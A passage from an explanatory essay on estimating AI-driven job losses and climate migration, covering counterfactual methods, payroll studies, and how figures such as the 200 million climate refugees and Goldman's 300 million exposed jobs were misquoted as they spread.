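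Whether those 100 cuts belong in a total of AI job losses depends on what the total is for. A mayor planning unemployment support should include them, because those people might still have jobs if the company had spent less on AI, but someone using the total to judge how many jobs AI can do should leave them out.

Both counts omit people whom employers never hired. When an employer freezes a vacancy or lets a team shrink as people retire, there is no layoff, so there is no announcement or notice. As with Randall's farmer, the loss happens slowly and no single event marks it. There may be many such people, since Goldman's estimate for slower hiring was about 5 million jobs.

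### Do companies blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway?

Critics call this "AI-washing". A writer who posts as random walker argues that it seems to be the basis for the belief that AI is replacing software engineers, and cites the New York notices as evidence. The notices show that employers who willingly mention AI to the public don't mention it on the form, but not which statement is false. A company that exaggerated AI's role in its press release would leave the box blank, and so would a company that had replaced people with AI and didn't want to admit it to the state.

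Labor market data gives the critics less support than it seems to, because the job cuts that employers attribute to AI come to less than 0.1% of US workers in 2026. National data would look almost the same whether all of the employers' claims were honest or none were. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor analytics firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that her firm wasn't seeing AI replace workers en masse. That is good evidence against claims of mass replacement, but not against employers' claims about these much smaller cuts.

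Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, doubts that automation explains the layoffs, since there is little evidence of productivity gains. He cites the analytics company ActivTrak, which reported that people who use AI at work put in 90 minutes more a day than people who don't. But busy people may be quicker to try AI, and workers who kept their jobs may be covering for colleagues who lost theirs. AI could therefore have caused layoffs even if the remaining staff work longer hours.

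The drop after May is harder to interpret. Employers cited AI for only about 8,700 cuts from August to October, and by the end of October market and economic conditions had overtaken AI as the most cited reason for the year so far. If AI were simply the most flattering excuse available, employers should have kept using it, though the explanations companies favor can change quickly. A company that had really restructured around AI in May would have had little reason to announce it again in August.

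The best evidence that some of the claims are true comes from outside the announcements. Goldman's economists found weaker payroll growth and higher unemployment in the parts of the economy that had adopted more AI, and they named marketing, graphic design, customer service and some tech jobs as areas where AI was holding employment down. Statistical comparisons like this have their own difficulties, but they don't rely on what employers choose to say. The findings support the idea that AI is reducing employment in those fields, but they can't confirm any particular company's claim, since a company in an affected field may still have cut jobs because a product failed.

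The most useful check on a single announcement is whether the company can say what AI now does. A reporter or a former employee could test the claim "We are reducing claims staff by 200 because software now approves claims under $500," but not "We are becoming an AI-first organization." A vague statement doesn't prove that the company is using AI as an excuse, but it isn't enough evidence to count those jobs among the ones AI has taken over.

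### What the new reporting laws would add

Several states are trying to get better answers by asking employers more precise questions. Since October 2026, Connecticut has required employers to say in their layoff notices whether AI or other technological change played a part. California passed a similar law in September that takes effect in July 2027 and requires the state to publish a quarterly summary of technological displacement. These laws will produce official counts for more places, but employers will still name the cause, so California's count could also be close to zero.

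New York's AI Labor Information Act would go further. The legislature had passed it, and by late August 2026 it was awaiting the governor's signature (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026). Publicly traded companies and businesses with more than 50 employees would report each year how many workers AI had displaced and how many working hours it had cut, along with the jobs and hours it had added, so the state could publish both net and gross figures.

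The act would also require companies to report positions they eliminated because of AI after workers left. That would count some of the losses that the Challenger count and the checkbox both leave out. It would probably still miss the extra staff a growing company would once have hired but now doesn't, because nobody has left those positions.

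## Choosing what to compare against

Layoff counts leave out people whom employers would have hired if not for AI. To measure those losses, researchers have to estimate what employment would have been without AI, and different methods can give very different answers.

Suppose payroll figures show that insurers in one city employed 1,000 young claims clerks in 2022 and 900 in 2026, and three researchers use those figures to estimate how many of these jobs were lost to AI. The number of clerks had been growing by 2% a year, so an economist who extends that trend expects 1,082 clerks in 2026 and attributes 182 missing jobs to AI. Another economist compares the clerks with young warehouse workers in the same city, whose numbers fell by 4%. The same percentage decline would leave 960 clerks, so she attributes 60 lost jobs to AI. A modeler who simulates the city's insurance business without AI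 gets 930 clerks and attributes 30 lost jobs to AI.

Comparing against a past trend is easiest, but it counts everything else that changed after 2022, such as higher interest rates, as an effect of AI. The start date matters too. In May 2026 the Goldman Sachs economists Elsie Peng and Ronnie Walker counted about 450,000 fewer openings than in 2019 in the office jobs most exposed to AI, according to Miami Herald's *Goldman Sachs says AI job-loss fears are overblown*. Employers were short of workers for those jobs when ChatGPT arrived, so a count that started in 2022 would probably show a bigger drop. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) suggests that AI's effects may be appearing as slower hiring, but readers can't judge how many jobs are missing without knowing how many were expected.

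Comparing workers exposed to AI with a less exposed group removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a recession. The comparison fails if something other than AI hit one group harder, or if AI also changed the comparison group. For example, if warehouse workers are the comparison group and clerks who can't find office work take warehouse jobs, the warehouse group grows and the clerks' loss looks larger than it was.

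A model lets a researcher remove one cause while holding the others constant. But the result reflects only what the modeler included, and nobody can check it because nobody can observe a world without AI or without climate change. Climate researchers mostly accept this limitation when they estimate global totals, since warming reaches every country and leaves no unaffected group to compare against. Labor economists can instead compare occupations or companies.

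### The World Bank's run without climate change

The World Bank's Groundswell reports of 2018 and 2021 used a gravity model, in which large populations attract people and the attraction weakens with distance. Schewel, Dickerson and colleagues (2024) explain in *How well can we predict climate migration?* that modelers first project where people will live if populations and economies develop but climate change has no effect. They then repeat the projection with climate impacts, such as lower crop yields and scarcer water, and treat the differences between the two population maps as climate migration.

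Suppose a farming district would have 1,000,000 residents in 2050 without climate impacts and 940,000 with them, and a nearby city would have 2,000,000 without them and 2,060,000 with them. The modelers would report 60,000 climate migrants, although the model doesn't simulate anyone moving from the district to the city.

Repeating this for different emissions and development scenarios gives the averages of 78, 125 and 170 million people by 2050. Each is the difference between two runs, so it excludes people who would have moved anyway. That is a big improvement on Myers, who assumed that everyone at risk would leave. But because the 170 million leaves out those other movers, comparing it with all internal migration today greatly exaggerates the importance of climate change.

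The method has its own biases. Schewel and colleagues warn that many gravity models hold birth and death rates constant. If drought raises a district's death rate, such a model can count the extra deaths as people moving away. Many people move only a few miles after a climate shock, and census data that mostly records moves between provinces can miss them. And if 60,000 people leave a district while 50,000 others arrive, comparing population maps shows only the net loss of 10,000.

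The published ranges are also probably too narrow. In *Modeling climate migration*, Beyer, Schewe and Abel (2023) write that Groundswell's intervals cover uncertainty in only one of several inputs and don't account for how well the model fits the data. They also report that Groundswell projected more climate mobility in Africa as warming increases, while a follow-up model for Africa with a similar method projected the opposite. Schewel and colleagues say gravity models have reproduced past shifts in where people live, but they regard numerical estimates of future climate migration as speculative and recommend using the models to explore possible futures.

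### Whether climate change has already moved people

Researchers could make the same comparison for the past, but they rarely have. In 2022, decades after global totals of climate refugees began circulating, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, wrote that the contribution of long-term climate change to observed displacement or migration "has not been quantified so far". Schewe and Beyer (2025) quote this statement in *The magnitude of climate change-induced migration* and judge that it still broadly holds.

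The IPCC also had high confidence that climate and weather are important drivers of migration. Both statements can be true, because a researcher who knows exactly how many people leave after a drought still needs to know how many droughts would have happened without global warming.

Schewe and Beyer found only two continental or global models that researchers had used to attribute past migration to climate change. In one, climate change had reduced international moves from African countries by tens of thousands over 30 years, because it slowed economic growth in poor countries and left people less able to afford a move. In the other, climate change had added about 5 million net international moves and 170 million moves from the countryside to cities over 40 years. The results don't necessarily conflict, because the first model covered only the effect through national income. But someone who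 wanted a large number or a negative one could cite a model for it.

Schewe and Beyer cite evidence that climate change has already widened the income gap between countries, so a comparison with a world without warming leaves out part of the effect if it keeps today's incomes. Emigration also affects later migration, since it leaves fewer people behind to move but can help relatives follow. Schewe and Beyer suggest starting with the easier question of how migration would change if the climate returned at once to its preindustrial state. The answer would omit effects that built up over decades, but researchers could get it by connecting existing migration models to existing climate simulations.

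Projections that use a proper counterfactual still disagree. Schewe and Beyer compared seven models and found that their estimates of additional international migration from African countries by about 2050 differed by a factor of roughly 100, even after leaving out the highest and lowest. For migration within African countries, the estimates ranged from about 7 million fewer moves to about 110 million more. Only two of the seven modeling teams had checked their models against past migration, and neither model reproduced how migration had changed over time. These estimates disagree more than the early, discredited totals did, which is partly to the researchers' credit, since the early totals were copied from one another and these are independent.

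### What a 13% relative decline means

Labor economists usually compare groups with a method called difference-in-differences. They subtract the change in employment in a less exposed group from the change in an exposed group over the same period. Quite different employment histories can produce the same difference.

The table gives four invented histories. In each, 1,000 young people work in exposed jobs and 1,000 in less exposed jobs in 2022.

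| What happened by 2026 | Exposed jobs | Less exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed jobs shrank, the others held steady | 870 (-13%) | 1,000 (0%) |
| Exposed jobs shrank a little, the others grew | 957 (-4.3%) | 1,100 (+10%) |
| Both grew | 1,044 (+4.4%) | 1,200 (+20%) |
| Both shrank | 783 (-21.7%) | 900 (-10%) |

In every row, exposed employment is 87% of what it would have been if it had kept pace with the less exposed jobs, so an economist would report a relative decline of 13%. The headline "AI wipes out 13% of young workers' jobs" is accurate only for the first row. In the third row, more people work in exposed jobs than before.

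Some economists subtract the percentage changes instead of dividing. The gap in the second row is then 4.3 + 10 = 14.3 percentage points. Both methods are valid, but comparisons between studies shouldn't mix percentages with percentage points.

### Young workers in the payroll records

The 13% in the example is the headline figure Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported for the relative decline among young workers in exposed jobs, using payroll data to July 2025. Their estimate rose to 16% with data to September, and to 19% in the August 2026 revision, which uses data to June 2026.

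The 13%, 16% and 19% figures don't form a series, because the first two came from regressions that adjusted for changes affecting whole companies, while the 19% is a plain comparison of growth rates. By that simpler method, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025, so it grew by 4 points in 11 months. A journalist who reported a rise from 13% to 19% would overstate the increase by half.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms every month from January 2021, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers at a time. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by their 2023 scores for exposure to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups between November 2022 and June 2026, while it grew about 10% in the other three. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, which is the 19% shortfall. So more than 40% of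 the gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs.

The gap in young workers' employment in exposed jobs opened mainly because employers hired fewer of them, so layoff counts miss most of it. Young workers left these jobs less often than before, and departures fell at least as much as in the least exposed jobs. Employment across all ages in the most exposed occupations still rose by about 4%, compared with 6% across the whole sample, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread displacement.

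Older workers provide a second comparison. They do the same exposed jobs in the same industries, but showed no comparable gap between exposed and less exposed occupations. Anyone who blames a general slump in office work would have to explain this difference between older and younger workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also separated occupations by how people use Claude. Young workers' employment fell where people mostly hand tasks over to Claude, but not where they mostly use it to help with their own work. The fall was also steepest in the states where people use Claude most. These patterns fit an AI explanation better than most alternatives, although they can't prove it.

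### Interest rates, the pandemic and college degrees

Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and companies hire less when borrowing is expensive. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* reports that the economists Iscenko and Curto Millet found in 2026 that job postings had declined more in AI-exposed occupations, but that the decline began in 2022, before ChatGPT. Economists at the New York Fed also found that the gap in postings between more and less exposed occupations opened before ChatGPT.

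Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the interest-rate explanation by adjusting for how strongly each occupation had reacted to past rate changes. Among the youngest workers, the gap between the most and least AI-exposed occupations was 17.9 points before the adjustment and 17.8 after it. But as they acknowledge, their measure of interest-rate sensitivity predates 2020 and mostly captures industries that make physical goods, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected office work. The gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked, which is better evidence against the interest-rate explanation.

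The pandemic is a harder problem because it pushed the two groups apart in the other direction. Employment of young people in the most exposed jobs rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, since office staff could work from home and restaurant staff couldn't. That relative employment has since fallen about 30 points. An economist who measured from mid-2020 would blame AI for the whole fall, including the 13 points that only reversed the pandemic rise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure from November 2022, when the gap was roughly back to its 2018-2019 level, and find a further fall of about 17 points.

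If the pandemic were the whole explanation, the gap should have stopped near its old level, and it didn't. But a slower change already under way, such as employers losing interest in training juniors who work from home, could have pushed it further. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list remote work and pandemic-era schooling alongside AI as possible causes.

Adjusting for education makes the biggest difference. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the gap for the youngest workers shrank from about 18 points to 9. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduced it to 8, which was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

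Whether to adjust for education depends on why graduates are struggling. If lockdowns left recent graduates less prepared, an economist who doesn't adjust will blame AI for the effects of the lockdowns. If AI is especially good at what colleges teach, adjusting removes part of the effect she wants to measure. She can't tell from the data which explanation is right because education and exposure overlap so much. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% college graduates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues sensibly report the range of 9 to 18 points.

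ADP's customers also tend to be larger than the average employer, and more of their staff work in exposed occupations. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 points in the ADP records and 2.2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The 2.2-point gap could easily be chance. The two sources matched closely for professional, information and financial services. They differed mainly in education, health care and public administration, and part of that difference may come from changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey.

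In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) write of whether AI caused the gap, "We cannot yet answer that question definitively." They add that after they improved the data, the results that adjust for changes in each company's overall hiring became more sensitive to modeling choices. News reports of the 19% figure should include these caveats.

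### Choosing which graduates to compare

Two papers from September 2026 seem to contradict each other about new graduates. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu compared recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026 with that of older graduates and of young people without a degree. They found no significant relative rise, even after counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. *Graduating into Disruption*, a Census Bureau working paper, compares graduates by college major and reports that employment initially fell by 5 percentage points among those with the most AI-exposed majors, and their earnings fell by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors.

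Both results can be right. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop is employed, so she doesn't raise the unemployment rate, but her earnings drop. And if nursing graduates do well while programmers do badly, graduates as a whole can keep up with everyone else. A student choosing a major needs to compare majors, while a government deciding whether graduates need emergency help would start by comparing graduates with everyone else.

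Researchers can also build a comparison group instead of choosing one. Synthetic difference-in-differences weights the less exposed occupations so that, combined, they follow the same path as the exposed ones before ChatGPT. Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025) used this method in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* and found that earnings rose in highly exposed occupations. Edlich and Slok found that pay grew more slowly in occupations where people use AI heavily. The two teams also measured exposure differently, and changing the exposure scores can reverse a result, so the comparison group may not explain why their findings differ.

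### Danish workers who use chatbots and those who don't

Some companies that employ people in exposed occupations use AI, and others don't. If AI is reducing hiring, hiring should fall more at the companies that use it, unless the others are cutting back in anticipation. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, tested this in Denmark, where the statistics office can link survey answers to official records of everyone's pay, hours and occupation. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, journalists, accountants and teachers.

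Workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than similar workers who had neither used them nor been encouraged to. But they had already earned more before ChatGPT existed, so comparing only current earnings would have been badly misleading. When Humlum and Vestergaard compared how each group's earnings had changed since November 2022, the difference disappeared, and they could rule out an average effect on earnings or hours larger than 2% in either direction.

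Humlum and Vestergaard found the same for employers. Young workers' employment has fallen in several exposed occupations in Denmark, as in the US, but it fell no faster at workplaces that encourage chatbot use. They also calculate how much of the decline chatbot adoption at these workplaces could explain. About 43% of workplaces encourage chatbots, and the data allow the share of early-career staff there to have fallen by at most a third of a percentage point relative to other workplaces. Multiplying the two gives 0.14 points, so differences between adopting and other workplaces can explain less than a quarter of the actual decline, which was about 0.6 points from a base of about 8%.

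Humlum and Vestergaard call the main weakness of this design the "missing intercept". Comparing users with non-users measures only the difference between them, so anything AI did to both groups cancels out. If companies without chatbots froze hiring because they expected AI to do the work soon, the comparison would hide the loss. If companies with chatbots grew by hiring staff away from competitors, it would show growth that didn't occur in the country as a whole.

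The 11 occupations kept a stable share of about 20% of all hours and earnings in Denmark, and 99.5% of non-users said AI had not affected their pay. This is reassuring about pay, but employees are unlikely to know about jobs their company decided not to advertise.

The Danish records end in December 2024, and much of the American gap opened later. The results are strong evidence against large effects in the first two years, but the AI systems that companies adopted in 2025 and 2026 could do considerably more.

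### Comparing the whole job market with its own past

The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, asks whether Americans are changing occupations unusually fast. It measures the change with a dissimilarity index, the share of workers who would have to switch occupations to restore the earlier mix. If office work falls from 30% to 27% of jobs, care work rises from 20% to 22%, and everything else rises from 50% to 51%, the changes add up to 6 points. Each move counts once as a loss and once as a gain, so the index is half that, or 3%.

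Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) compares the change in the mix of occupations since November 2022 with earlier periods. The researchers found that the mix was changing faster than in the past, but not by much, and that the acceleration began before AI was in wide use. They also found no sign that exposure to AI was related to changes in employment or unemployment. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, they explain that if AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people would be working in the occupations most at risk. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that their analysis of 14 October 2026 still found no clear link between AI use and employment.

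This is good evidence against a mass loss of jobs, but losses in a small group barely change a measure of the whole workforce. Workers aged 22 to 25 are less than 10% of the ADP sample, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups of occupations in 2022. An 11% fall in employment among that 57% comes to at most 0.6% of all workers. The Yale and Stanford findings are therefore compatible.

An index of the job mix would also miss losses spread evenly across occupations. If every occupation shrank by 5%, the mix would stay the same and the index would be zero. AI probably won't affect all jobs equally, but a recession that AI made worse might cut them almost equally, so the index is most useful alongside the employment rate.

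### Why the gaps don't add up to a national total

Multiplying the 19% shortfall by the number of young people in exposed jobs does not give the number of jobs lost to AI, as the ADP figures show. Of every 1,000 workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022, 570 were in the more exposed jobs and 430 in the less exposed ones. By June 2026 there were 507 and 473, so the total had fallen by 20, to 980.

If the exposed jobs had also grown by 10%, there would have been 627 of them, so the shortfall is 120 jobs. Total employment fell by only 20. To estimate total job losses from the shortfall, a forecaster has to know how fast both groups would have grown without AI, which the payroll records don't show. The table shows what different assumptions about that growth would imply.

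| Growth of both groups without AI | Exposed jobs | Less exposed jobs | Total | Jobs lost to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 570 | 430 | 1,000 | 20 |
| 10% | 627 | 473 | 1,100 | 120 |
| 20% | 684 | 516 | 1,200 | 220 |

In the first row, AI kept 63 people out of exposed jobs, and 43 of them found less exposed ones. Each of those 43 widened the gap twice, by leaving one group and joining the other. In the last row, AI also reduced the number of less exposed jobs by 43, perhaps because people without office salaries eat out less, and the comparison does not count that loss. The gap between the groups is 19% in all three rows.

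Edlich and Slok's figures for pay have the same problem. They multiplied a gap between high-use and low-use occupations across 5.8 million workers to get a loss of $28 billion a year, which they called a conservative lower bound. It is a lower bound only if AI didn't raise pay in the low-use occupations. If building data centers pushed up electricians' wages, part of the $28 billion is a gain for electricians rather than a loss for office workers.

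Getting a national total from a gap between groups therefore requires an economic model of how workers and customers move between them. Humlum and Vestergaard built one for Denmark and concluded that, under reasonable assumptions about how employers respond to wages, effects near zero for both workers and workplaces imply an effect near zero for whole occupations. That inference is safer than one from the American results would be, because a group that hasn't changed has little effect on other groups.

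## Tracing how a number spread

Brynjolfsson and colleagues attach conditions to their 19% figure, but most people who hear it will get it from a headline or a speech that leaves the conditions out. A reader can often recover them by tracing the number back to its origin. This means finding the source cited for the latest claim, checking whether the number was calculated there or quoted from someone else, and repeating the check on each earlier source until reaching a calculation. The reader can then go through the same documents in chronological order and compare the wording.

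Sometimes a number can't be traced past the article that printed it. In 2019 VICE News told readers that climate change would create 1.5 billion migrants by 2050. The migration scholar Hein de Haas complained in a post for the International Migration Institute that VICE gave no evidence or source. A number like that deserves no weight until somebody shows how they got it.

### From Bernie Sanders back to Norman Myers

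In a Democratic presidential debate in November 2019, Senator Bernie Sanders said the United Nations "is telling us" to expect "hundreds of millions of climate refugees" in the years to come. *Unpacking Sanders’ ‘Climate Refugee’ Statistic* found that the UN had not endorsed any such estimate. The head of UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, had said in 2011 that there was "no consensus" on a number, and in 2016 the International Organization for Migration (IOM) called the totals of 200 million to 1 billion "guesstimates". Sanders's campaign didn't respond to a request for the source. The closest match was a remark a UN official made 11 years before the debate.

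The official was Craig Johnstone, UNHCR's deputy head. In December 2008 he said the agency was planning on the basis of "conservative estimates" that global warming would force 200 million to 250 million people from their homes by mid-century, or about six million a year (Rowling 2008, for Reuters). UNHCR's own documents show where the yearly figure came from. In one undated text, the agency gives a range of 250 million to a billion and picks the smaller number "with admittedly no basis whatsoever". Dividing 250 million by the 42 years to 2050 gives about six million a year. Two weeks before Johnstone spoke, a senior adviser at the agency used the same range of 250 million to a billion and the same yearly figure in a set of slides, *Climate change, migration, and human displacement* (Riera 2008). One slide also contrasts "creative extrapolation" with empirical evidence.

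The range almost certainly came from Christian Aid's *Human tide*, published the year before. In that report, the 250 million is only the climate part of the billion, so the agency's "conservative" figure wasn't a lower estimate of the same total. Christian Aid had taken the 250 million from its interview with Norman Myers. If Sanders's claim came from Johnstone's remark, the United Nations figure traces back in three steps to what Myers told the charity in March 2007.

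Other people altered Johnstone's words within days. UNHCR (2008) itself announced that "by the most conservative predictions up to 250 million people will be displaced". The sentence contradicts itself, because "up to" marks a maximum and "most conservative" marks a minimum. Dialogue Earth's *Climate may uproot 6 million yearly* summarized the Reuters story as what the agency "predicts" and blamed sudden weather disasters for the whole 200 to 250 million, although Johnstone had attributed only half of the movement to them. Separately, Zemo Partnership, a British low-carbon transport group, put UNHCR's name beside the billion in the headline of its news item *Climate change could mean a billion refugees by 2050*, although the article reports Johnstone as saying that nobody could forecast the number with confidence.

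Durand-Delacre and colleagues observe that press releases and news stories usually give a single number from the top of the published range.

### From the Stern Review to Chris Bryant

Myers's 200 million also spread through a more respectable source, the British government's 2006 Stern Review on the economics of climate change. The review cited a 1995 work by Myers and a co-author for one estimate, that 150 to 200 million people may be displaced by mid-century. The broadcaster RFE/RL then covered the review in a photo gallery, *The Stern Report*, with the caption "Melting ice caps will raise sea levels enough to displace 200 million people." The caption changed "may" to "will" and left out the date, the lower end of the range and the fact that this was one estimate among several. It also gave rising seas as the only cause, though Myers had attributed about a quarter of his total to drought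 and other disruption.

IOM wrote in a policy brief that "up to 200 million people could be on the move" by 2050 because of environmental factors, and credited the figure to Myers. In May 2009 IISD (2009), a research institute that reports on UN policy, summarized what seems to be the same brief, writing that "about 200 million people are expected to migrate". The summary changed a maximum to a best guess and a possibility to an expectation, and it left out Myers. The summarizer had no obvious reason to exaggerate and was probably shortening a sentence.

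With Myers's name missing, later writers credited whoever had quoted him. A Migration Policy Institute article gives a range of 50 million to 200 million for 2050, crediting the low figure to the UN University and the high one to IOM and the Stern Review. Neither IOM nor Stern had calculated the 200 million. The 50 million looks like the UN University's warning for 2010 with the date changed to 2050, and that warning matched an older forecast by Myers. If so, both ends of the range came from him, and they were for different dates.

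A reader looking for confirmation would have found plenty. Durand-Delacre and colleagues list a 2007 Friends of the Earth report and a 2010 academic article by Biermann and Boas that give 200 million or more, both of which cite Myers directly. IOM repeatedly called 200 million the most widely cited figure, which was true but showed only how often people had quoted it. IOM's publications also included warnings, and one from 2009 reported that critics had dismissed the number as "apocalyptic".

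In an August 2013 speech, the Labour politician Chris Bryant said 20 million people had been "displaced by climate change", confusing disasters with climate change, and that "the UN estimates of 200 million such refugees" might be about right. His numbers match the published description of IOM's *Migration, Environment and Climate Change*, which gives 20 million people displaced by extreme weather in 2008, 4.6 million displaced by conflict, and 200 million as the most cited estimate for 2050. Many people quoted 200 million, so that number alone wouldn't identify his source, but 4.6 million is much more distinctive. When tracing a claim, it helps to search for the least round number in it.

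IOM didn't join the UN system until 2016, so if the book was Bryant's source, the estimate wasn't from a UN agency. When the BBC asked the UN about the 200 million, it replied that it could not comment "in any way" on the accuracy of a figure it "did not produce". That was correct, but it left out the UN's part in spreading the number. The BBC's *How many climate migrants will there be?* (2013) notes that the president of the UN General Assembly had mentioned the figure in 2008, the same year as Johnstone. Tim Harford, who presents the BBC Radio 4 program that asked the question, concluded that the UN was happy to use the figure but not to defend it.

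Bryant told the BBC he had said only that climate change might create 200 million migrants, not that it "will create" them. He has a point, because his wording, "may be about right", is more careful than most versions of the claim. But he also said the number would exceed the total number of migrants in the world, a total that counts people who have crossed a border. Myers had made clear that many of his environmental refugees would stay in their own countries.

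### What the IPCC took from Myers

The IPCC is the leading authority on climate, and sources disagree about whether it endorsed the number. Hannah Barnes, who reported the Radio 4 story, said the IPCC had "unquestioningly adopted" Myers's work. Geographical magazine later wrote that IPCC documents had referenced Myers's prediction. But François Gemenne, a migration researcher at the University of Liège, has said that the IPCC's assessments never reproduced the figure.

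For *Evolution of climate-related migration and displacement in IPCC reporting*, McLeman, Hevesi and Cadham (2025) searched 28 IPCC reports for words such as "migration", "displaced" and "refugee", and read every match in context.

In 1990 the IPCC used the term "environmental refugees" freely, drawing on Jacobson's work, a Royal Society lecture and a speech by a retired American military officer. In 1995 it published its own numbers, largely from books and reports by the chapter's authors. They expected about 2.7 million extra migrants worldwide if the planet warmed by 2.5°C, and up to 32 million displaced people in Bangladesh if the sea rose by a meter.

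The final chapter of the 2001 assessment has a table of large-scale dangers that includes "Destabilization of international order by environmental refugees" and cites Myers as evidence. Yet the chapter on Asia explains that people migrate for many reasons and that migrants can benefit cities.

By 2007 the IPCC had mostly replaced "environmental refugees" with "environmental migrants". It explained that projections were difficult because moves are often temporary, people move for several reasons, reliable data are scarce, and there is no agreed definition. It also charted a projection in which displacement by rising seas peaked at slightly more than 4 million people in the 2080s, about a fortieth of the 162 million whom Myers had counted as at risk from the sea by 2050. Its 2012 report on extreme events cautioned against using the word "refugees" at all.

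The improvement was uneven. In 2014 one chapter warned against firm projections, while another repeated that rising seas could displace hundreds of millions by 2100, depending on how well countries adapted. In the 2019 report on land, claims linking climate change to migration and conflict reached the summary for policymakers, with low or medium confidence, although earlier assessments had cautioned against that link. A different chapter of that report noted that existing forecasts mostly count people exposed to hazards.

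So Gemenne seems to be right about the number, since none of the estimates that McLeman and colleagues describe is Myers's 200 million. Barnes was right that the IPCC had relied on Myers's work, but "unquestioningly adopted" is too strong, because the work appeared in one table that the same assessment contradicted elsewhere. McLeman and colleagues found that most lead authors on the unreliable chapters had never published research on migration. A citation to the IPCC is therefore weak unless it names the chapter.

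### How one study of jobs became many

In 2019 Coelli and Borland wrote in The Conversation that researchers had cited Frey and Osborne's 2013 paper more than 4,300 times, not counting newspaper headlines. They found that the major predictions of job losses to automation in Australia came directly from it.

A researcher can easily produce a national estimate by matching the probabilities for American occupations to another country's list of jobs and adding up the workers whose jobs score above 0.7. If this gives 40% for one country and 55% for another, both figures depend on the same workshop in Oxford, even though they look like the results of two studies. If the experts there were wrong about accountants, both estimates contain the same error.

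Even estimates that seem to compete can share this origin. Noahpinion quotes a 2018 article that contrasts two estimates of the share of jobs at high risk in rich countries, 57% from Citibank and Oxford and 14% from the OECD. The 57% is based on Frey and Osborne's paper, which also supplied the probabilities for the earlier OECD study that found 9% in the US, and some of the data for PwC's 38%. Averaging the 57%, 47%, 38% and 9% as if they were independent would therefore count one set of labels four times.

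The wording changed too. Frey and Osborne had estimated which jobs it would become technically possible to automate, and Coelli and Borland say headlines almost entirely lost the distinction between jobs that could be automated and jobs that would be. The climate figure had lost its date as it spread, but the date on the jobs figure became firmer. The 2013 paper gave an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two", which later writers turned into "the next ten or so years" or "the next 20 years".

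### How 300 million exposed jobs became lost jobs

Goldman Sachs's estimate changed within days as people repeated it, while similar changes to Myers's number took years. Hatzius and colleagues wrote that AI could "expose the equivalent of" 300 million full-time jobs to automation. Noahpinion soon collected examples of how others reported the figure. A widely shared tweet reported 300 million lost jobs, and Forbes described them as "lost or degraded". The newsletter publisher Inside.com reported that 25% of jobs were at risk of replacement, but the 25% was a share of work, and the bank's figure for jobs replaced was 7%.

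The most important word people dropped as they repeated the number was "equivalent". According to the summary that Noahpinion quotes, AI might take over a quarter to a half of the workload in exposed occupations. If that held worldwide, 300 million full-time jobs' worth of work would be spread over 600 million to 1.2 billion people, each losing part of their tasks. The headline therefore greatly overstated how many people Goldman expected to lose their jobs, and probably understated how many people's work would change.

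The bank's report was not publicly available, which probably made accurate reporting harder. Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, had to rely on summaries to correct the headlines. Bloomberg and CNN still got the story right at the time.

### Project Iceberg and the Senate staff report

Two figures from 2025 show how much of this can happen at or near the start of a chain. In November, researchers from MIT and Oak Ridge National Laboratory published the Iceberg Index, which estimated that AI could technically perform skills worth 11.7% of US wages, about $1.2 trillion a year. The visible part was the 2.2% concentrated in computing and technology. The researchers said the index measured exposure and did not predict job losses, but news stories reported that AI could already replace 11.7% of the workforce.

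The 11.7% figure measures a share of wages, which can differ from the share of workers AI could replace. Suppose an office has ten staff on equal pay and AI could do 11.7% of each person's work. The office would score 11.7%, even though AI couldn't replace anyone in it. The headline would be right only if the exposed skills added up to whole jobs, held by people on average pay.

A month earlier, the minority staff of the Senate committee that handles labor issues had warned that AI and automation could destroy nearly 100 million US jobs within ten years. Sanders, the committee's senior minority member, had repeated an old number in 2019, but this time his staff produced their own by having ChatGPT assess occupations from government job descriptions. A loss of 100 million jobs would be 60% of about 167 million workers, while Goldman Sachs later forecast 9% over the same length of time.

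The staff published this figure as jobs destroyed, so nobody had to misquote it to turn exposure into loss. It is also hard to trace further back, because ChatGPT learned from a huge amount of text, including years of articles about the 47% and the 300 million, and its answers may partly repeat them with no footnote to follow. A critic can still rerun the exercise with other models. When Yin and colleagues reran the 2023 exposure ratings, they showed how much models' ratings can differ, so a single chatbot's total should carry little weight.

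### Critics who misquote

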